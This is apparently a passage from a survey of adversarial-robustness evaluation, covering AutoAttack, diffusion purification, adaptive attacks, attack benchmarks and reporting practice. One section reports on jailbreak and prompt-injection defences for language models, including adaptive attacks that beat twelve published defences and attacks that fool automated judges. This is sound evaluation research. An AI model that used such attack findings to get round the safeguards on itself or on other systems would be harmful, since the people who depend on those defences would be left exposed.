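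The attackers acknowledged the mistake in December 2024 and published the corrected figures in the table. They now save the finished images to disk and test them with a separate program. The corrected version also includes results from Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, who were evaluating the defence at the same time. The attack based on PGD reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11.3%, and the one based on Auto-PGD reduced it to 13.8%. Because two different attacks gave such similar results, another error as large as the first is unlikely.

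Fort's own revised figure is a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, which he measured by attacking a stronger network that used all 54 layers of its ResNet-152. This is compatible with the 13.6% that Zhang and colleagues found, because the networks differ and an attack designed by somebody else might lower Fort's figure too. Both results are far below the original 48%.

He also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure of the model. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people chose the same wrong labels as the network, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. If a perturbation of 8/255 changes what a small, blurry picture appears to show, a robust model should change its answer. But a test with two images and a restricted choice of answers can't establish how often this happens. It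 would have to happen on about half of all images to explain the drop on CIFAR-10, but many of the adversarial images that Zhang and colleagues published still look like the original class.

### Diffusion-based purification

PixelDefend's idea of cleaning the image first returned with better generative models. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, add random noise to the incoming image and then use a diffusion model to remove it step by step. The hope is that the attacker's changes disappear along with the noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. The noisy image is

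$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z$$

where x_a is the attacked image, z is Gaussian noise, and a smaller α means more noise. If colour values run from −1 to 1 and α is 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. That is about five times the largest change an attacker may make to any value at a limit of 8/255. Too little noise would leave the perturbation in place, and too much would erase the object itself.

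Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. The proof gives no lower bound on robust accuracy, so they still had to test their defence, DiffPure, by attacking it. A white-box attack needs gradients through the whole denoising process, which runs a large network dozens of times, and memory use grows with the number of steps. They used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs only a constant amount of memory. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), DiffPure's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 70.64% on CIFAR-10. Its lead over adversarial training was up to 5.44 points.

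However, the adjoint method gives accurate gradients only if the equation is solved with little numerical error. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reviewed existing evaluation methods and recommended a more reliable one. Building on such work, *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient by storing some intermediate results and recalculating the rest when needed. The attack was ordinary PGD with many steps, and each gradient was averaged over many random draws. It reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 45.83%, 25 points below the AutoAttack result. Some of that difference may come from the denoising procedure, since this version of DiffPure used a different one with 100 steps. But the AutoAttack result also depended on the gradients the suite received, and an attack suite can't correct for bad gradients by itself.

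BPDA, the shortcut that broke PixelDefend, works less well against diffusion purifiers. It treats the purifier as though it returned the image unchanged, which is nearly true of blurring or JPEG compression. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images, so BPDA's approximate gradients don't match what the system does. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that purifiers with a short denoising process are more vulnerable because their gradients are easier to compute. A longer process may therefore seem more robust partly because it makes the attacker's calculation harder.

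Randomness in a defence also raises its score. Suppose the noise causes a wrong label on 20% of runs for some attacked image. A test with a single run will count the image as robust four times out of five, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purification against an attacker who knows the random draws in advance. Purification then did little to remove the perturbation, which suggests that its robustness came mainly from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise.

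In the example, a majority vote over many runs would almost always give the correct label. But according to Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues found that purification collapses under correct gradients even with a majority vote. Their software, DiffBreak, includes an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes to the image. *TARO* (2026) tested this attack on a version of DiffPure and reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. That figure isn't comparable with 45.83%, because the attack limits how different the image looks instead of how much each colour value changes.

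Researchers have since tried to make purification more robust. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* proposes training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations so that it learns to remove them. *TARO* proposes a purifier that is substantially more robust under the low-frequency attack. This is encouraging, but the attack was designed for earlier purifiers, and the result comes from the same paper that proposes the new one.

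### The case for adaptive attacks, and its costs

Developers know a public suite's attacks in advance, so they can end up, even unintentionally, with a design that defeats those particular attacks. If they try many ideas and keep the one with the highest AutoAttack score, they will tend to favour ideas that AutoAttack happens to handle badly. A real attacker can study the finished defence and respond to it. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

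Scores from adaptive attacks are hard to compare because they depend on the attacker's skill and patience. A lower score for one defence may only mean that somebody worked harder to break it. The attack code is usually new, so it is also more likely to contain mistakes like the one Fort found. Much of this evidence also comes from the same people. Carlini helped write the re-evaluations of 2018, 2020 and 2024, and Tramèr helped write the last two. These re-evaluations therefore don't independently confirm that adaptive attacks are important, although anyone can check an individual adversarial example.

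Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. If developers change the defence because of the results, the attack has served as validation, and someone has to design a new attack for the revised defence.

### Validation and test behaviours for language models

Researchers now face the same problem with defences for large language models. Some are designed to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce harmful material, and others to stop prompt injections, in which text from a third party, such as an email, makes the model act against its user's wishes. Researchers usually measure these defences by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, so lower is better.

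Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, built a standard test for jailbreaks from 510 harmful requests, which they call behaviours. They set aside 100 behaviours for validation and 410 for testing, and forbid developers of attacks or defences to tune on the test behaviours or on close paraphrases of them. For one behaviour y, the success rate over N attack prompts is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

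where f(x_i) is the model's reply to prompt x_i, and the judge c returns 1 if the reply carries out the behaviour or clearly attempts to.

The split serves the same purpose as the split between validation and test images. It tests whether a defence that refuses the harmful requests used in development also refuses new ones, but not whether it withstands a new attack method. A developer could therefore follow the rule, use the same attack on both sets of behaviours, and still have a large attack gap.

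In the same paper, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against GCG, an automated attack that uses gradients to choose its text. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of attempts against this model, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two versions of Meta's Llama 2. But the training helped much less against attacks that work differently from GCG. They also tested 18 attack methods on 33 models, and every model was weak against at least one attack. They rank models by the average success rate over all attacks, although a real attacker could choose the most effective one for each request.

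Many developers test with a fixed list of attack prompts that worked against older models. This is an even weaker test than PGD-10, which computes a new perturbation for each network, because nobody has adjusted the prompts to the defence under test. The developer may also have trained on similar prompts. Using such a list is like testing an image classifier only with adversarial images transferred from another network, which are usually much weaker than images computed for the classifier itself. Like an internal validation score, the list is still useful for noticing when a change makes the model worse.

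### Twelve language-model defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks that adjust to the defence's responses. They produced the attacks with gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence they chose the attack they expected to work best, and followed the original paper's test procedure where they could.

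Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's was 2% on AgentDojo, a test of models that use tools on a user's behalf. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had rates as low as 1% when Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's fixed attacks on them. The adaptive attacks gave these results:

| Approach | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Additional instructions to the model | Spotlighting | over 95% |
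| | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%; 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. They also can't be used to estimate how often language-model defences fail in general, because Nasr and colleagues, who again included Carlini and Tramèr, picked the twelve to cover a range of techniques. But a rise from 1% or 2% to over 95% is too large for differences in procedure to explain, and it occurred with several unrelated techniques.

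The results for the detectors and for MELON depend on what the attacker knows. The automated search received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, which a real attacker might not see. Knowing MELON's design raised the attack's success rate by 19 points. Nasr and colleagues also assumed that attackers had large computing resources, and didn't measure how much effort each attack took. A defence that fails under these conditions may still stop careless attackers, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have some practical value for this reason.

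Automated attacks are less dependable against language models than against image classifiers. Text has no gradient that leads smoothly from one wording to another, and a small change in wording can change the reply completely. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants in all of them. The comparison favours the humans, since a case counted as a success if any one of them succeeded. Still, the result means that no automated suite for language models is yet as reliable as AutoAttack is for standard image classifiers, where the strongest known attack usually lowers the score only slightly below what AutoAttack finds.

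### Errors by automated judges

An image attack has succeeded if the label is wrong, which a computer can check exactly. With language models, somebody has to decide whether a reply is harmful, and evaluators usually leave this to another model. If the judge recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share f of the failures, a true success rate s appears as

$$s_{\text{measured}} = t\,s + f\,(1-s)$$

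With t = 90% and f = 5%, a true rate of 2% is measured as 6.7%, and a true rate of 95% is measured as 85.8%. The measured rate can therefore be too high or too low, unlike with images, where a valid attack can never make a model look less robust than it is.

The errors grow when an attack searches for prompts whose replies the judge accepts. Suppose an attack tries 20 prompts for each behaviour, none of them works, and the judge wrongly accepts each reply with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The attack will then record at least one false success on about 64% of the behaviours. Real errors are less independent, but an attack that uses the judge's scores to choose its prompts can also target the judge's weaknesses.

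Mazeika and colleagues tested judges on replies that are easy to misread, such as a refusal that goes on to comply, a harmless paragraph, or harmful text about some other request. Many judges from earlier work did badly, so the researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 as their own judge and checked its accuracy on replies that people had labelled. They also recommend scoring an attack with a judge that it didn't use during its search. The length of the replies also needs to be set in advance, because with the simple word-matching judges of earlier papers, changing only the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model could generate altered the success rate by up to 30%. Nasr and colleagues warn that adversarial examples can also fool automated judges, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

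## Tests of the standardised suites themselves

The case reports show AutoAttack overstating robustness by tens of points, but mostly on defences that are randomised or that rebuild the image before classifying it. For ordinary deterministic networks, researchers have tested the suite by looking for stronger attacks, trying other perturbation limits, showing the attacked images to people, and removing parts of the suite to see what changes.

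### Adaptive Auto Attack

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, compared AutoAttack with their own attack on 35 CIFAR-10 and 12 CIFAR-100 networks. Their attack gave a lower robust accuracy on every network, by 0.1 points on average. It is adaptive in the sense that it adjusts itself using the results of its first round; nobody redesigns it for each defence.

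The attack is a form of PGD with restarts that differs from ordinary PGD in two ways, the first of which is the starting point. Before each search, the attack gives every class a random weight between −1 and 1 and moves the image in the direction that most changes the weighted sum of the logits. In tests on 11 networks, Liu and colleagues found that the weights behind successful attacks were biased in a similar direction on any one network. On some networks, it helped to start by raising the correct class's score, which they suspect results from gradient masking. After the first round, the attack draws new weights with the same bias as the successful ones.

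The other change is that the attack stops attempting difficult images. Before each restart, it ranks the images by their loss and skips those with the lowest values. The skipped share grows by 10 percentage points per restart until it reaches 90%, and then more slowly to 97%. The attack uses the saved steps on images where it is more likely to succeed.

On average, the attack used 10.4 times fewer forward passes (which compute the network's output) and 5.4 times fewer backward passes (which compute gradients) than AutoAttack. On three networks that had shown signs of gradient masking in Croce and Hein's survey, it used only about 2.7 times fewer forward passes and 1.5 times fewer backward passes.

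Liu and colleagues showed that AutoAttack wastes computation, but the extra reduction in robust accuracy they found hardly affects comparisons between models. Only six of the 47 scores fell by more than 0.2 points, and the largest fall was 0.46. Among the 35 CIFAR-10 networks, only one pair changed places, with AutoAttack scores of 59.66% and 59.64%. The order of the CIFAR-100 networks stayed the same.

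### The frontier of the best known attacks

Beating AutoAttack by 0.1 points doesn't show how far either attack is from the best possible one. To estimate that distance, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) pooled 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks in *AttackBench*. They allowed each implementation up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and recorded the smallest perturbation with which it changed the label.

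The smallest perturbation found by any attack in the pool, taken separately for each image, forms the attack frontier. Suppose two attacks succeed on three images with the following perturbations, in levels out of 255:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Images surviving at a limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 4 | 10 | 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Attack B | 9 | 6 | 11 | 2 of 3 |
| Frontier | 4 | 6 | 11 | 1 of 3 |

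At a perturbation limit of 8 levels, robust accuracy is 67% under each attack alone but 33% under the frontier, which combines the attacks. The frontier extends Goodfellow's attack bundling to every limit at once.

To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues plot robust accuracy against the limit ε. The curve starts at the clean accuracy ρ₀ and falls as ε grows. Let ε₀ be the limit at which the frontier's curve reaches zero, S the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and S* the area under the frontier's curve. The attack's optimality is then

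$$\xi = \frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - S}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - S^{*}}$$

If the network classifies all three images correctly without an attack, ρ₀ is 1 and ε₀ is 11. Each area is then the average perturbation, with values above 11 counted as 11. The areas are 8.33 for attack A, 8.67 for attack B and 7 for the frontier, so A's optimality is 67% and B's is 58%. An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 100%.

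Under the ℓ∞ norm, targeted Auto-PGD, which is part of AutoAttack, ranked first on both datasets, scoring 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. No attack reached 100% under any norm, so combining attacks can still improve results. Cinà and colleagues scored only single attacks, not AutoAttack as a whole. Their frontier is the best result among the attacks in the pool, so if every attack misses the same perturbation, an attack can score 100% and still overstate robustness.

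Different implementations of the same attack also performed very differently. Under the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original code for Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART's version makes five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its budget before trying small perturbations. A larger budget might narrow the gap.

### Ensembles fitted to a query budget

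Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used the same index to build alternatives to AutoAttack. They set aside 13 of 30 robust models for testing and used the other 17 to decide how to divide forward and backward passes among seven gradient-based attacks. Their procedure starts with no attacks and, at each step, gives more passes to whichever attack would raise average optimality most per added pass. They stopped at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, which gave three ensembles, each extending the one before.

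The table shows the number of held-out models, out of 13, on which the largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack. The standard ℓ∞ limits, taken from RobustBench, are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The last column compares robust accuracy under the ensemble with that under AutoAttack, so a negative number means the ensemble was the stronger attack.

| Norm | Over the whole curve | At the standard limit | Average difference at the standard limit |
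|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | −0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | −1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | +0.2 points |

The comparison over the whole curve puts AutoAttack at a disadvantage because AutoAttack tests one limit at a time. Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten limits and join the results with straight lines. They then scored it against a frontier built from the attacks in their own pool.

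At the standard ℓ∞ limits, which most published comparisons use, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger. It beat the ensemble on eight held-out models, tied on four and lost on one by 0.2 points. It also needed at most 6,691 passes per image on these models, just over half the ensemble's budget.

AutoAttack did worst under ℓ2, but none of the 13 held-out models had been through ℓ2 adversarial training. The study's four CIFAR-10 networks trained for ℓ2 were all among the 17 used to build the ensembles. AutoAttack and the ensemble differed by at most 0.1 points on these four, even though the ensemble had been fitted to them. AutoAttack therefore seems to be weak under ℓ2 mainly when the networks weren't trained to resist ℓ2 perturbations.

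The ensembles contain no gradient-free attack, and Scionis and colleagues accept that the ensembles don't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients. AutoAttack is still the safer choice for an unfamiliar defence because it includes Square Attack, which is gradient-free.

Nested ensembles let a developer stop testing early. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, further passes can only lower it, so the developer can reject the new model after a third of the passes. But the established model's curve is also only an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it below the rejected model's. The decision is therefore safe only to the extent that the ensemble works about equally well on both models.

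### Rankings at other perturbation limits

RobustBench ranks models at a single perturbation limit ε, so its leaderboard does not show whether a model that leads at that limit trails at another. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, one ImageNet network led another in robust accuracy by 53.9% to 45.2% at 4/255 but fell behind it at larger limits.

Scionis and colleagues ranked their models with AutoAttack at ten perturbation limits. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking across the range of limits. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places.

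These changes in ranking probably overstate the risk for a typical leaderboard. At very small perturbation limits, the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy, and at very large ones it depends on the few images that are still classified correctly. The CIFAR-10 models were also trained against different types of perturbation (ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞), and each ranking was based on 1,000 images. Under ℓ∞, the ImageNet pair above was the only one that Scionis and colleagues saw change order beyond the standard limit.

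They propose ranking models by the whole curve instead. For each image, they take the largest perturbation that any model in the pool withstands, which gives the curve of an imaginary best defence. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the imaginary one.

For the 20 CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞, the ranking by this index is almost the same as AutoAttack's ranking at 8/255. One network rises from third to first, the fourth and fifth swap places, and the rest keep their order apart from ties. On ImageNet, the network that led at 4/255 drops to fourth, but it had led the second by only 0.1 points. The 8/255 limit is arbitrary, but on CIFAR-10 it summarises the whole ℓ∞ curve quite well.

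The choice of norm strongly affects how networks rank. The CIFAR-10 network that ranks first under ℓ∞ is 16th under ℓ2, 14th under ℓ1 and 13th under ℓ0, which limits how many input values an attack may change. A suite score under one norm is therefore poor evidence of robustness in general.

### Attacked images that people also misread

Fort used two images to argue that a perturbation within 8/255 can change what a small picture appears to show. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues examined the question on a larger scale, using the network that leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list with 73.71% robust accuracy.

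Under AutoAttack, this network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, each classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. They found 727 images invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of the wrong class. The rest showed no clear object.

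On average, the three people classified about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly. If they would also have been right about the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Removing the invalid images changes the figures as follows:

| | All images | Without the 727 |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

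A perfect suite score may therefore be neither attainable nor desirable. If the 727 judgements are right, a classifier that labels images as people do can score at most about 92.7%. The true maximum is probably lower, because AutoAttack chose its perturbations to fool this particular network. Against another network, it might make different images unrecognisable, including some of the 7,371 that nobody checked. A model that scored 97% would have to assign the original label to many images that no longer look like that class.

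Bartoldson and colleagues estimated a similar ceiling with a different method. They trained many networks, varying network size and the amount and quality of the synthetic training images, and fitted formulas to the results. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computation developers use. The agreement between the two estimates is suggestive, but the prediction extrapolates far beyond the networks they trained. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while training their best network took a little over 10²¹.

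The human study is also small, and its raters belonged to the team whose network was being tested. Their accuracy was below 90% even on the clean images, so the attack didn't cause every invalid image.

The corrected score of 79.49% is no use for ranking models, because it leaves out only images that this network got wrong. Suppose another network also scores 73.71% on the full test set, but classifies half of the 727 excluded images correctly. On the reduced test set it would score only 75.6%, compared with 79.49% for the first network. A fair correction would need people to check the attacked images separately for each model.

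### Easily detected perturbations and larger images

Lorenz and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong. Even simple detectors recognise its adversarial images almost perfectly, so a real attacker using it would rarely get past a system that checks its inputs. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) looks for traces of the attack in an image's frequencies, which describe how quickly colours vary from pixel to pixel.

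The fact that a detector can recognise AutoAttack's output is a good argument for adding a detector to a real system, but a weak one against the suite score. Robust accuracy depends on whether a harmful perturbation exists within the limit, so a perturbation that fools the classifier counts as a failure even if a detector would catch it. AutoAttack is also not designed to evade detection. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for perturbations that fool both it and the classifier. To measure the robustness of the combined system, an evaluator would need an adaptive attack that targets both, and a detector that recognises AutoAttack's usual output may not recognise the output of such an attack.

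Lorenz and colleagues report that AutoAttack, unlike other methods, becomes less effective as image resolution increases. If so, its scores on large images are looser upper bounds than its scores on CIFAR-10. Scionis and colleagues provide a partial check, because they ran AutoAttack and their own ensembles on ten ImageNet models. At the standard ℓ∞ limit, AutoAttack's score was no higher than the largest ensemble's on nine models and 0.5 points higher on the tenth, so it evidently wasn't falling behind other attacks in that test.

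Under ℓ2, however, the ensemble gave a lower robust accuracy on all ten ImageNet models, by up to 4.8 points, whereas the largest difference on the CIFAR-10 models was 1.5 points. This fits the claim about resolution, but all ten ImageNet models had been trained for ℓ∞, and the ℓ2 limit was six times as large as on CIFAR-10. RobustBench uses only ℓ∞ for ImageNet, so this possible weakness doesn't affect its leaderboard.

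### What each attack in the suite adds

AutoAttack may also do more work than it needs to. Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More?*, ran the suite one stage at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. They chose three robust networks without masked gradients and the network of Xiao and colleagues, which has them. The table gives the robust accuracy left after each stage, in percent, for runs with random starting points:

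| Network | APGD-CE | + targeted APGD-DLR | + FAB | + Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 71.4 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| A PreActResNet-18 | 61.2 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| A vision transformer | 60.0 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 34.4 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 13.7 |

On the first three networks, the two forms of Auto-PGD accounted for nearly all the successful attacks. For the network of Wang and colleagues, they used 1,440 of the 6,683 forward and backward passes per image. FAB used another 1,850 and Square Attack 3,393, but neither broke any more images. On the network of Xiao and colleagues, Square Attack lowered the score by a further 9.6 points. Turning the random starting points on or off made almost no difference on the first three networks.

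Melis, Scionis and colleagues recommend running just the two forms of Auto-PGD on standard robust models and using the full suite only when an evaluator suspects gradient masking. However, masking can arise without anyone suspecting it, as in Li and colleagues' unstable TRADES run, where Square Attack broke many images that Auto-PGD missed. Dropping Square Attack would also disable AutoAttack's warning of masked gradients.

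Dropping FAB is easier to justify, and would have cut the passes on Wang and colleagues' network by 28%. But four networks are too few to settle the question, and in Croce and Hein's survey FAB was the strongest single attack on several unusual defences.

For broad surveys of general-purpose networks, simpler attacks may be enough. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) needed a measure that took little enough computation to run on 326 ImageNet models, so they averaged accuracy under FGSM and PGD and divided by clean accuracy. They report that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions. Most of these models weren't built as defences, so gradient masking is less likely to have distorted the results. Errors also matter less in a survey of trends than in a comparison between two models.

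### Tuning a model to the suite

When developers use AutoAttack to choose between designs, it becomes a validation attack. How much this inflates the winning design's score depends on how the designs differ.

Suppose a developer trains 20 variants of a defence and keeps the one with the highest AutoAttack score. Each score is the variant's true robust accuracy plus the amount by which AutoAttack overstates it. Let these two quantities vary between variants independently and roughly normally, with standard deviations σ_R and σ_G. On average, the real share of the winner's lead over the other variants is

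$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_G^2}$$

Among variants of ordinary adversarial training, the standard deviation might be 0.3 points for true robustness (σ_R) and 0.1 points for AutoAttack's overestimate of it (σ_G). The highest-scoring variant would then score about 0.6 points above the average, and 90% of that lead would be real. If the variants change a component that disturbs gradients, σ_G might be 2 points. The highest-scoring variant would then score about 3.8 points above the average, but less than 0.1 points of that lead would be real. A leaderboard can have the same effect across research groups, because a design whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates is more likely to reach the top.

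Deliberate tuning would be hard to prove from outside, because developers seldom publish the variants they rejected. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Scionis and colleagues report a case of it, but they weren't looking for one. Their results allow an indirect test, because a different attack should lower the scores of models tuned to AutoAttack more than the scores of other models.

Liu and colleagues list 35 CIFAR-10 networks, 18 of which have published scores within 0.05 points of AutoAttack's, presumably in most cases because the developers had used AutoAttack themselves. Adaptive Auto Attack lowered the scores of these 18 by 0.10 points on average and never by more than 0.15. It lowered the other 17 by 0.17 points on average, whereas tuning to AutoAttack would have made the first group fall further. Scionis and colleagues included more recent models, and their largest ensemble never gave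 an ℓ∞ score more than 0.5 points below AutoAttack's at the standard limit.

Both tests rely on gradient attacks closely related to Auto-PGD, so they would probably miss a model that had come to resist Auto-PGD by disturbing its gradients. MeanSparse and the neural ODE on RobustBench, whose apparent gains disappeared under adapted attacks, fit that description. Tuning to the suite could produce such a model, but so could an honest design that happens to disturb gradients.

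*RobustBench* invites outside attacks partly to counter such tuning. Developers can also avoid the problem by not using AutoAttack during development. Gowal and colleagues relied on PGD-40 and their own suite, and published a robust accuracy of 65.87% for their best network. AutoAttack later gave 65.88%. A developer who has already used AutoAttack to choose between designs needs an attack from outside the suite for the final test. If the design changes how gradients flow through the network, that attack should be adaptive.

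## Survey of practice: what papers report and what guidelines ask

Outsiders can rerun AutoAttack on a published network, but only its developers know how they chose that network and what else they tried. Guidelines ask developers to disclose much of this, and recent papers vary widely in how much they report.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues wrote their guide because other researchers had quickly refuted most papers that proposed defences. They included each item in its checklist because it would have exposed flaws in several real evaluations. These items bear most directly on validation and suite scores:

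| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Double the number of attack steps | The attack had not converged, if accuracy falls |
| Start the search from at least ten random points | The result depended on the starting point |
| Use an attack that played no part in training | The network resists only the training attack |
| Add a gradient-free attack and compare results image by image | Masked gradients, if it succeeds where gradient attacks fail |
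| Transfer adversarial images from a similar network | Masked gradients, if these images do more damage than a white-box attack |
| Try at least 10,000 random perturbations per image | The attack misses perturbations that a blind search finds |
| Raise the perturbation limit until accuracy reaches zero | A fault in the attack, if some images never fail |
| Remove the defence but keep the other changes to the network | Those other changes block the attack, if the network still looks robust |

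PGD-10, which runs only 10 steps, may well fail the first test. Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to need up to 100 or even 1,000 steps, and they mention a case that needed a million. But an attack can pass the test and still be weak, because more searching can't make up for an unsuitable loss function, as Addepalli and colleagues found.

Gradient-free attacks can also stop too early. According to the guide, they often need more than 100,000 queries per image, but AutoAttack limits Square Attack to 5,000. Square Attack revealed the weakness of Xiao and colleagues' network when run with 30 restarts, which allowed up to 150,000 queries per image.

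By the guide's standard, AutoAttack alone isn't an adequate test of a new defence. Carlini and colleagues consider even the best existing attacks insufficient at their default settings, because designers tuned these attacks against older defences. They want developers to ask why a defence might stop an attack and to adapt the attack accordingly.

The checklist has no item on how developers choose a checkpoint or which images they use to choose it. A developer could therefore follow every item and still use the test set to pick the best of 200 checkpoints. The omission is understandable, because the checklist appeared a year before Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting.

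Carlini and colleagues also warn against following the list mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), for example, answers the checklist point by point, but its threat model entry mostly lists things the defence doesn't have, such as a detector or masked gradients. The entry leaves out the attacker's goal and the perturbation limit.

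Another recommendation is to publish the code and the exact model used to produce each score. For their 2018 re-evaluations, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues could get the source code for all thirteen defences they re-evaluated, either publicly or on request. Outside re-evaluations were still rare when Carlini and colleagues wrote; they estimated one for every ten papers proposing a defence.

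### Five recent papers

In five papers from 2025 and 2026, researchers combine quick attacks with an attack suite in different ways. The papers aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common each procedure is. Two are by Brooks and colleagues and by Hesse and colleagues, and the other three have quite different aims. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, try to make networks rely less on misleading backgrounds. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaces the final layer of existing robust networks. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, study attacks that reconstruct people's faces from a face-recognition network.

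| Work | Robustness tests | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks and colleagues | PGD-20 for stopping, then APGD-CE and AutoAttack | 1,024 validation images for stopping |
| Luo and colleagues | PGD, AutoAttack, and the train–test gap under PGD-10 | Test images, plus training images for the gap |
| Hesse and colleagues | FGSM and PGD, with AutoAttack in an appendix | ImageNet evaluation images |
| Torp and colleagues | AutoAttack at several limits | 1,024 validation images |
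| Wang | Reduced AutoAttack and an adaptive attack | 2,500 test images on CIFAR |

Brooks and colleagues report accuracy under both a single attack, APGD-CE, and the full AutoAttack suite. They started with a simple loss that rewards large margins, then added a period of ordinary training, and then an exponential penalty. Accuracy under APGD-CE rose from 14.29% to 27.64% and then to 49.26%. They conclude that both additions improve robustness, but the three networks' accuracy under AutoAttack was only 0%, 0% and 0.13%. The paper acknowledges this, but if it had reported only the APGD-CE results, readers would have had no reason to doubt the conclusion.

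The results of Luo and colleagues look more ordinary. On CIFAR-10, the eight methods they compare have attack gaps of 5.0 to 7.4 points between PGD-10 and AutoAttack. Their own method, HICAT, ranks first under both attacks, but its lead over AWP falls from 4.1 points under PGD-10 to 2.7 under AutoAttack. Three methods in the middle of the ranking reverse their order, but they are within 0.4 points of one another under either attack, so the reversal may be due to chance.

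### The train–test gap

Luo and colleagues also report a "robust generalization gap", which is robust accuracy under PGD-10 on the training images minus that on the test images. This measures robust overfitting and is unrelated to the attack gap. A network that scores 60% under PGD-10 on both sets has a train–test gap of zero, even if AutoAttack would reduce its accuracy to 10%. On CIFAR-10, HICAT has the smallest train–test gap of the eight methods and the second-largest attack gap.

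A small train–test gap can also mean that a network is too small to fit its training data well. With HICAT, the gap is 1.21 points on the older VGG-16 and 2.86 points on a wide residual network, but the wide network is more robust, scoring 54.56% under AutoAttack compared with 47.03% for VGG-16. Readers can use the gap to check for overfitting, but they need the test score to judge robustness.

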